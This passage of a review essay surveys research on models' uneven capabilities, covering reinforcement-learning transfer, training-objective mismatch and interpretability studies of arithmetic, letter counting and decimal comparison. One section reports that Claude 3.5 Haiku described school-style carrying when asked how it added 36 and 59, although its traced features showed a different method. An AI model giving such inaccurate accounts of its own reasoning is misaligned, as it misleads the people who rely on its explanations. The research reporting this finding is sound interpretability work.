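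*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning transferred little to other domains. The study compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. But results varied widely between models, and eight of the 18 got worse in their own training domain. Without the two largest gains, both by models from the same family, the average change in training domains would be slightly negative.

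In a more informative controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and programming but got worse at knowledge-heavy tasks. They conclude that gains carry over between tasks that need similar reasoning. But when they repeated the mathematics training on a different small model, its average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, whereas the first model's had fallen by 1.8.

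Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, got a more favourable result with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, its average on four tests that require little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. Its average on four other reasoning tests rose from 30% to 51%. Training the model instead to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems lowered its average on the tests that require little reasoning to 29% or 21%, depending on the kind of solution.

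Some of this transfer may be less impressive than it looks. More than half of the gain on the other reasoning tests comes from a planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The models trained by imitation reached 69% on the same benchmark. Since quite different training methods produced nearly the same jump from a very low score, the original model was most likely not answering in a usable way. The score for following instructions, which was already high, barely moved (69.2% to 70.0%).

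The starting model matters too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The paper explains this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In its simplified mathematical model, a new task $x$ has a set $M$ of strategies that work. Training on similar problems favours a set $S$ and eliminates the rest, but keeps the relative preferences $\pi_0$ that the original model had among the survivors. The probability of choosing a strategy that works is then

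$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M \mid x)}{\pi_0(S \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a model calculates step by step 50% of the time, lists all possibilities 30% of the time and relies on background knowledge 20% of the time, and that mathematics training keeps only the first two approaches. On a new task that requires listing possibilities, the model's chance of choosing the right approach rises from 30% to $0.3/0.8 = 37.5\%$. On a task that requires background knowledge, it falls from 20% to zero. Real training is less drastic, but Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of distinct approaches Qwen used per question, across 240 questions, fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from training on artificial puzzles. A preference for working out a problem's structure carried over to mathematics, but skill at carrying out the steps still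 required practice in mathematics.

None of these experiments separates the effect of the training questions from the effect of the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. The reward came from either an automatic checker or a reward model, a network used in chatbot training to predict preferences. The reward model is not given the correct answer. The conversation score in the table is the AlpacaEval win rate, as judged by another language model.

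| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Both improved programming by about 24 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Better formatting explains little of the gain in mathematics, because only 1.8% of the original model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Mathematics training still did better on the hardest contest problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% for conversation training.

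Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on checked mathematics problems improved conversation, but only to about half the level that conversation training reached. More checked data did not close the gap. A model trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects, scored 30.3%. Training in rewarded domains therefore improved unrewarded ones, but left a large gap in conversation, which the checker could not assess. These models are tiny compared with those of the leading laboratories, and outsiders cannot tell whether the same proportions hold there.

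### What would count against this account

If the training objective explains the capability profile, a system should perform better on the more common or more practised of two equally complex tasks, and its errors should lean towards probable text. Rewarded domains should improve most, and other domains should improve only to the extent that they share strategies with the rewarded ones. Evidence against this account would include good performance on tasks that are both rare and unpractised, persistent weakness on tasks that are common and easy to check, and rewards that fail to improve performance in their own domain.

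Hu and colleagues trained a copy of a model on 40,000 knowledge questions, and it got significantly worse at knowledge-heavy tasks but better at mathematics. They suggest that knowledge questions have too little in common for practice on one to help with another. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that rewarding correct answers in a domain doesn't guarantee a peak there.

Reading analogue clocks is a persistent weakness. Clocks are common, and a simple program can draw any number of them and check the answers, yet the leading model in Stanford's AI Index often misread them. Models have also struggled to multiply long numbers, another common and easily checked task, because of what networks learn internally.

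It may well be true that no laboratory has trained on clocks, but defending the account this way makes it hard to test. If we infer what a laboratory focused on from its model's strengths, we can't then use that focus to explain those strengths. The work on ciphers avoids this problem because McCoy and colleagues counted how often tasks appear in C4 independently of how well the models did. An equally good test for the peaks that reinforcement learning produces would need the laboratories' lists of training environments.

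The objective is only one of several influences on the profile. McCoy and colleagues also name the training data and the network's design, which they compare to the human eye, with its blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. Trouble with clocks, for example, could come from the way a network encodes images, in which case neither the frequency of clocks nor the reward would be the main cause.

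*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines how a training objective affects the information a network represents internally. The experiment uses very small networks and an artificial game, so that the right answer is known for every position. In each round, the network sees a board with four weights distributed over five slots and predicts the next board's category. The prediction depends only on the total weight in slot 1 and a hidden switch that earlier boards have set to on or off. After training, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity) could recover the total in slot 1 for 97–98% of boards, but the totals in the other slots for only 5–10%. Training had made these other totals, which the objective did not require, harder to recover than they were at the start.

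The networks still failed at some of what the objective required. Their average error was almost zero, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were off by about 0.25, as large an error as if they had the switch in the wrong position. Some failures remained even when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals as extra input. Knowing what the networks had to learn therefore did not explain every error, even in a game with a fully known objective.

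### Explaining a weakness and finding a mismatch

The claim that the training objective explains where a model is weak is separate from the claim that the objective differs from what people want. McCoy and colleagues use the word "mismatch" broadly, illustrating it with both the blind spot and the human taste for fatty food, which was useful when food was scarce and is harmful now. The blind spot is a defect, whereas the taste for fat does what evolution shaped it to do but conflicts with what many people now want.

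The cipher errors are more like the blind spot. When a text gives a coded sentence followed by its solution, and the next word is "owl", predicting "own" is a mistake by both the training objective and the user's standard. The error persists because such texts are rare and contribute very little to the total loss.

A training objective can also differ from what people want without causing a weakness in the system. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include how long people spend watching videos. A system trained to increase that time could become better than any person at keeping viewers watching, and many viewers might still wish they had watched less.

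One can often tell the cases apart by comparing how the training objective scores the bad answer and the answer people wanted. If the bad answer scores lower, the model hasn't fully learned its task, and more practice on similar examples should help. If it scores higher, there is an objective mismatch, and more training will tend to make the problem worse. The scores can also be equal, as when a checker that looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same reward to a clear explanation and an unreadable one. This may be why 46 times as many checked questions did so little for conversation in the comparison by Yin and colleagues.

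Current models go through several kinds of training, which can reward different answers to the same question. A rater might approve of "walk" as the answer to the repair-shop question, but a program that checked whether the car had reached the shop would give it no reward.

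## What makes an internal mechanism robust: the case of arithmetic

Tsiokos's small networks made errors even in a game with a fully known training objective, so to explain what a model gets right and wrong, we also have to look at how it computes its answers. Arithmetic is well suited to this because every problem has one right answer, and the possible methods, from memorization to a general procedure, are easy to tell apart in theory.

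A robust mechanism is a single computation that covers a whole domain, such as the addition of any two numbers below 100. It must also work on inputs unlike those in training, and the model must use it whenever the task calls for it, whether the problem is written as a sum, a sentence or a column in a table.

A lookup table, which stores one answer per problem, can meet the first condition. For two numbers from 0 to 99, it needs 10,000 entries. It fails the second condition because it has no answer for problems that were missing from training or fall outside its range, such as 100 + 1. A heuristic does apply to new inputs. For example, the sum of any two odd numbers is even, but this rules out only half of all numbers. Many heuristics together can narrow the choice to a single answer if enough of them apply and they don't conflict. The column addition taught at school needs only the 100 sums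 of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A general algorithm can therefore contain a lookup table, and column addition is general because it applies the same few steps to every input.

The third condition is that the rest of the model must pass the numbers in a word problem to the adding circuit, since even a perfect circuit is no help without them. The models that Wu and colleagues tested may have failed this condition, since they often had the common sense they needed but didn't apply it when the problem contained distracting numbers.

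### Addition on a clock face

The clearest example of a robust mechanism comes from a small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network was trained to do modular addition. Given two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. Hours on a clock add in a similar way, but the count restarts at 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer (the design behind language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy eventually came close to 100%.

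The network places each number on a circle. It represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point at angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It then combines the two inputs with a rule from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and a matching rule for the sine. Geometrically, this turns the dial by $a$ and then by $b$. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights turn the dial back by $c$, which gives $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The network does this for several values of $k$ at once and adds up the results, each with a positive weight $\alpha_k$:

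$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right).$$

The score is highest at the right answer because every term reaches its maximum there and nowhere else. A cosine never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns, which here means that $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and $k$ is between 1 and 112, this happens only if $a+b-c$ is itself a multiple of 113, which makes $c$ the correct remainder.

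One value of $k$ would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the next-best one. A clock with seven hours shows how a second value helps. On this clock, 5 + 4 = 2.

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
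| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With $k=1$ alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by 0.38. With both values of $k$, it leads by 1.60, because wrong answers that score well on one wave score badly on the other.

The main network in the study used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With 14 alone, an answer off by 8 would score 0.998, since $14 \times 8 = 112$ is just short of a full turn. With all five at equal weight, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

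Nanda and colleagues found this method in the network's weights and then tested it by removing parts. A sum of five such waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose considerably. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the other components had been contributing mostly noise. This is much stronger evidence than a high test score, because it shows that the network depends on the method and that the method is sufficient on its own.

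The same network began with something like a lookup table. In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the training problems and did poorly on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes, the clock method formed inside it, although its results on both sets of problems hardly changed. Accuracy on new problems rose sharply only when the memorised answers faded, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

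Memorisation and the clock method both gave the right answers on the training problems, so accuracy there could not favour either one. The researchers had also added weight decay, a seemingly minor training setting that penalises large weights, and this favoured the clock method because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

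The network meets the first condition for robustness within its domain. It meets the second in a limited sense. It had never seen 70% of the pairs, but it had seen every individual number, and it can't take in the number 113 or work with a different clock. It meets the third trivially because it has only one task. *Assign and Add* (2026) provides a slightly harder test with a small model that adds either plain numbers or the values of variables. The model's internal activity just before the last layer of neurons was very similar in both cases, which suggests that it uses one circuit for both.

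Robust mechanisms for the same task can also differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different circuits for modular addition. A well-known alternative to the clock method is called "Pizza".

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic in very different conditions, as a minor by-product of predicting text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined what four open models, all now old, had learned: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights. It used short prompts such as "226 - 68 =", covering the four basic operations, with numbers small enough to each form a single token. Most of the details below come from the smaller Llama model, but the other models gave similar results.

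They first looked for the circuit with activation patching, inserting activity from other problems, such as "21 + 17 =", into the run on "226 - 68 =". Only a few attention heads mattered. Each copies information about a number or the operator to the last position, after the equals sign, where neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the activity at that position from layer 16 onwards, but not reliably from earlier layers or other positions.

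The next step was to check how much of the model's behaviour this circuit explains. The researchers kept the circuit and replaced the activity of every other component with its average over all the arithmetic prompts. Let $NL$ be the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any token. The faithfulness of a circuit $c$ is then

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)},$$

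where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component averaged out. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 on average over the four operations. This doesn't mean that it would get 96% of the problems right, because a correct answer can come close to the highest score without reaching it.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. The researchers plotted each top neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers, and many plots showed a pattern that a person can describe. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a single input, for instance when the first number is even,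 and pass this information to later layers.

For 226 - 68, the neuron in layer 24 leaves 31 candidates. Suppose that another neuron boosts answers ending in 8 and a third boosts answers from 130 to 160 (both rules are invented). Then 158 is the only number that all three boost, although none of them computes 226 - 68. The real model adds up many more such contributions, each small. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

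An algorithm measured how common heuristic neurons are by comparing the problems that activate each neuron most with the problems that a given rule describes. A neuron counted as implementing the rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implemented heuristics.

Two further experiments tested whether the model depends on these rules. In the first, the researchers switched off all neurons of one heuristic type. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy dropped by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because several other rules still supported the right answer, and because some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule. In the second, the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules should apply to each problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching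 off the same number of heuristic neurons whose rules did not apply.

The bag of heuristics sometimes fails, and the researchers considered two explanations. One was that too few rules apply to the problems the model gets wrong. Slightly surprisingly, a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers found that more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong. The other explanation was that the rules apply but promote the right answer too weakly, either because neurons that should activate don't or because they contribute too little when they do. The data supported this explanation, since the total contribution to the right answer was lower on the failed problems. But the difference was slight, and a total doesn't show which neurons contributed too little.

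Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also trace how the rules developed. The heuristic neurons accumulated gradually, and they already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do it well. There was no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. In grokking, by contrast, one method takes over from another.

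Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. They point out that people defined the heuristic types, so the analysis could miss structure that people don't readily recognise. Showing that the heuristics are as unconnected as the word "bag" implies is harder than showing that they exist.

### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. A feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers traced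 which features influence which others, then tested the result by changing the activity of features in the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One pathway approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95.

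The estimate of 92 can be off by 3 without causing an error because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. The last-digit pathway leaves 85, 95 and 105 as the nearest candidates, and any estimate above 90 and below 100 picks out 95. The rough pathway also replaces carrying, since it determines the tens digit. The last-digit pathway is a lookup table, but it covers 100 possible pairs of final digits instead of 10,000 pairs of numbers.

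When the researchers asked the model how it had arrived at 95, it described the method people learn in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. They traced this longer conversation too and found the same features behind the 95 as before, so the model's explanation was a false report of what had happened inside it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to two separate learning processes. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe the school method. It learned to add because adding correctly improved its predictions, and no text described how its own circuits should do this.

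The study also contains some of the best evidence on the third condition. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active in many texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, one measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped to predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two final 9s changed the prediction to 1998, as expected if the model is adding. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but other features respond to the multiplication that follows, and the model gives 27.

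These examples show that the model uses its adding circuit in surprisingly varied places, but not that it uses the circuit whenever it should. Testing that would require collecting texts that call for addition and counting how often the feature stays inactive. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model recognises that a text calls for addition. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

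### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B scored 98.0%.

In each model, the internal activity for a number $a$ fits a shape that the researchers call a generalised helix. It combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, with four circles that have periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share one position, so this circle represents the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates even from odd numbers. Nine quantities describe a number: $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine of $2\pi a/T$ for each of the four periods.

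Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether the model actually uses the shape, since a close fit alone doesn't prove that it does. In GPT-J, they changed the first number in a problem and then restored the internal activity for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.3 points. Restoring only the activity described by the nine quantities raised it by 7.2 points, compared with 6.1 for a general-purpose summary of the same size.

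They propose that the models then add by turning each circle, as the small network of Nanda and colleagues does. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 moves 9 steps, from 6 to 5, the circle with period 2 ends at odd, and the circle with period 100 ends at 95. The number 195 would share all of these positions, so the model also needs the straight line to distinguish it from 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

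The evidence for the middle step, in which the model gets from two numbers to their sum, is incomplete. The helix for the sum is clearly present and influences the answer, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines that would produce it, so the use of trigonometry remains a hypothesis. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary in three of their five other tests, including multiplication by 1.5, so it may not capture everything the model uses in those three.

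GPT-J gets about one two-digit sum in five wrong, even though it represents numbers on the helix. An exact algorithm can therefore give unreliable answers when a network carries it out imprecisely. On the circle with period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error in the angle can change the answer. All three models did worse when the numbers were larger.

### One mechanism or several?

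Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models use an algorithm to add, but Nikankin and colleagues conclude that they don't. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

Much of the difference between the accounts seems to come from the level at which each team describes the model. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 looks like a heuristic on its own, but ten such neurons, one for each final digit, would together make up the circle with period 10. Claude's two pathways also fit both descriptions. The last-digit pathway serves the same function as the circle with period 10, and the rough pathway serves the same function as the straight line and the slowest circle.

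Small networks also learn modular multiplication, but earlier researchers found so many frequencies in them that the method seemed hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves. If $p$ is prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one suitable number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. With seven hours on the clock and powers of 3, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so $2 \times 6$ is $3^5$, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. The network was adding these exponents on a circle, and a few frequencies described it well once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent.

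Still, some heuristics are hard to describe in terms of circles. A wave with period 100 that favours answers from 150 to 180 also favours those from 250 to 280, whereas the neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe responds to only one range. They regard the periodic features earlier researchers found as only part of a more complex mechanism. The straight line in the helix might account for neurons that respond to a single range, but this would need testing on the larger numbers they used.

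The most direct evidence on how the two levels fit together comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model does ordinary addition and then converts the result, rather than using the 12-position circle one might expect: August is 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 becomes February. When they inserted the internal activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Inserting activity from the August question into an unrelated sum made the model answer "14".

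Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron in the period-5 group has two input parts. In questions about the time of day, one part responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of added hours leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Alone, this neuron follows a narrow rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. But every neuron in the group pushes the output in some direction on the circle with period 5, and the sum of these pushes points to the correct remainder. For 18 + 4, the sum points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

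Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Switching off just the two neurons for even and odd shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. So for the addition of small numbers in this model, the heuristics appear to be parts of one algorithm. I would not extend that conclusion to all four operations, because many of the important neurons in the earlier study served only one of them. The 28 neurons are also not the whole mechanism, because the rest of the model was intact in these tests.

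This adding circuit meets the three conditions fairly well. It handles most sums of small numbers, and the model uses it for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. The second condition is the hardest to judge, because most two-digit sums probably appeared in the model's training text, and nobody outside the company that trained it can check which ones did. Longer numbers would be a better test, but these studies mostly avoid numbers that take up more than one token. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained only on addition, how the model splits numbers into tokens determines whether circles form at all.

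Even the 2026 study used a model from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable published work on the leading models of 2026. All of these experiments also test answers that a model gives immediately. A current model can instead write out a long sum column by column or run a program, in which case the mechanism is partly in the written steps or the program.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the conversion from sums to months is less robust than the addition. When the number of added months was 12 or less, the model answered 82% of the questions about months correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. It also could not do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, although turning 14 into February is the same operation. The conversion may therefore be specific to months, though Feucht and colleagues did not study how it works. They also looked inside the model when it gave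 wrong answers to questions about longer intervals, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of these tests, the model had computed the correct sum, 30 in this example, but failed to convert it into the right month.

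## Internal causes of particular failures

When Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong month, the addition behind its answer was usually right, but nobody could have known this from the wrong answers alone. Researchers have looked inside models for the causes of four better-known failures: miscounting the letters in a word, judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.8, inventing facts about half-familiar people, and getting long multiplications wrong. The causes they propose fall into four kinds, which predict different experimental results.

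| Cause | What goes wrong | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| Lost input | Information that the task needs doesn't reach the part of the network that would use it | Supplying the information repairs the answer |
| Competing mechanisms | The network computes the right answer, but another computation outweighs it | Suppressing the competitor repairs the answer |
| Wrong switching | A mechanism that works is off when the task calls for it, or on when it doesn't | Flipping the switch changes the behaviour in both directions |
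| Mechanism never learned | Nothing in the network does the job | Changing the existing activity doesn't help, but different training does |

A mechanism is absent only if training never produced it. An existing mechanism can still fail because it doesn't receive the input it needs. In ARC-AGI-3, input was clearly lost when the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. That loss happened outside the network, and losses inside a network are harder to establish.

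### Counting letters

In 2024, leading chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reviews the explanations proposed at the time. The most popular was that models don't receive a word's individual letters. A model receives "strawberry" as a few tokens, each identified only by its number in a vocabulary, which doesn't indicate the letters it contains. Models also see little text in which somebody spells words out. Another explanation was a theoretical limit on how many letters a model can count, set by the size of its internal representations, but many models were already large enough for this limit not to matter.

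The token explanation is weaker than it sounds, because a model can learn its tokens' spellings from text, as GPT-4 evidently had. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested the explanation by splitting only the word in question into single-letter tokens. The models did about as well as before, or worse. A word split into single letters is an unusual input, which may have caused other problems, but revealing the letters should still have helped if hidden letters were the main obstacle.

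Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for the letter count inside the network. They tested open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", which the models had to complete immediately. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost regardless of the word, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly across the three numbers.

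The researchers then trained a probe for each letter and each layer to read the count from the model's internal activity, and tested the probes on words absent from their training data. At the word's last token, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, whether or not the model went on to give the right answer. The models had therefore encoded the letter counts, even when a word spanned several tokens. The count was harder to read at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy there stayed below 80% in every layer.

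To see where the answer goes wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a network's output weights to its activity partway through, as if the model had to answer early. At each stage they recorded

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer}).$$

The gap widened mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the neurons of the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, and the attention heads and neurons of the last layer added about 9 and 8 points respectively. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last layer's neurons accounted for nearly all of the effect. The researchers conclude that these models often compute the right count and then suppress it in favour of a simpler pattern, such as always answering "1". If so, errors in letter counting often come from competing mechanisms within the model.

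The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the count is present. The researchers measured the gap only on questions that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must end up ahead whatever the cause. "1" may also be the network's default answer when the signal carrying the count is too weak by the end of the prompt. The failure would then be a case of lost input after all, with the loss happening inside the network. Activation patching gave some direct support for suppression, since restoring the original activity of one attention head in Qwen's last layer made the right answer less likely, by 10–15% on the paper's scale. But Datta and colleagues did not switch off the late components to see whether the models then counted correctly, and they note that their methods don't give a complete causal picture.

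A related study, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), calls the problem a "routing failure", which fits the idea that the count exists but doesn't get to where it's needed. Failures in repeated-token counting and list counting may have different causes, however, and the title of *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) suggests that list counting alone may go wrong in several ways.

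Models with up to 9 billion weights did no better than small ones. Versions trained further to follow instructions did no better either, scoring around 40%. These results don't cover the way current chatbots work. A model that reasons before answering can write the word out letter by letter and count as it goes. In 2024, o1 could already form acronyms from the second letters of words almost without error.

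### Comparing 9.11 with 9.8

Many AI models in 2024 answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, investigated the error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using software that shows which neurons are active on a prompt, groups them by topic and lets the user suppress a group. Neurons associated with Bible verses and with dates were active on this question. When the researchers suppressed them, the model gave the right answer.

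Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so treating the numbers as verses or dates would explain the error. If the model had been unable to compare decimals at all, removing associations with the Bible should not have helped. The improvement suggests that the model has a working mechanism for comparing decimals, but a competing rule for ordering verses or dates outweighs it.

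The labels may not be reliable. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used another language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the descriptions match a human expert's in quality, but they judged this by automated metrics. A single neuron also often has several roles, so suppressing neurons labeled "Bible verses" may suppress something else too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since strengthened the case for working with neurons. They found that circuits made of neurons are about as compact as circuits made of features extracted by sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for splitting a network's activity into interpretable parts. A compact circuit can still have a wrong label, however, and Transluce's two founders co-wrote the paper.

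Someone who had read Transluce's launch letter reported a similar repair for letter counting. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's, while a group of neurons related to currency and Indian cities was active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With that group suppressed, the model correctly answered two. This is an anecdote about a single question, but it describes a kind of repair that Datta and colleagues did not attempt. It also suggests that the correct count was competing with an association with rupees, which is quite different from a habit of answering "1".

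Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same Llama model's answer depended on the layout of the prompt. With the question marked "Q:" and the answer "A:", the model wrongly chose 9.11. With a plain question followed by "Answer:", it correctly chose 9.8. He first suspected the layout markers, which accounted for 75.6% of the attention output in layer 10 in the failing layout and 59.4% in the working one. But the answer stayed wrong when he varied this share between 40% and 60%, so the markers' larger share was a side effect of the error, not its cause. The activity of the Bible neurons could also have been a side effect, which is why the result of suppressing them is much better evidence that they caused the error.

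When Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the working layout into the failing one, the model answered correctly. The reverse swap made it fail in the layout where it had been right. Swapping the attention output in layer 9 or 11 had no such effect, and copying entire layers produced gibberish. A swap that works in both directions is normally strong evidence that the two layouts lead to different computations at that point, though it doesn't show what the heads compute.

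The details warrant caution. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but he ran the model with randomness turned off, so repeating one question a thousand times provides little more evidence than asking it once. He states in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. The model failed on two of five pairs of numbers, and the repair worked on only one of those two.

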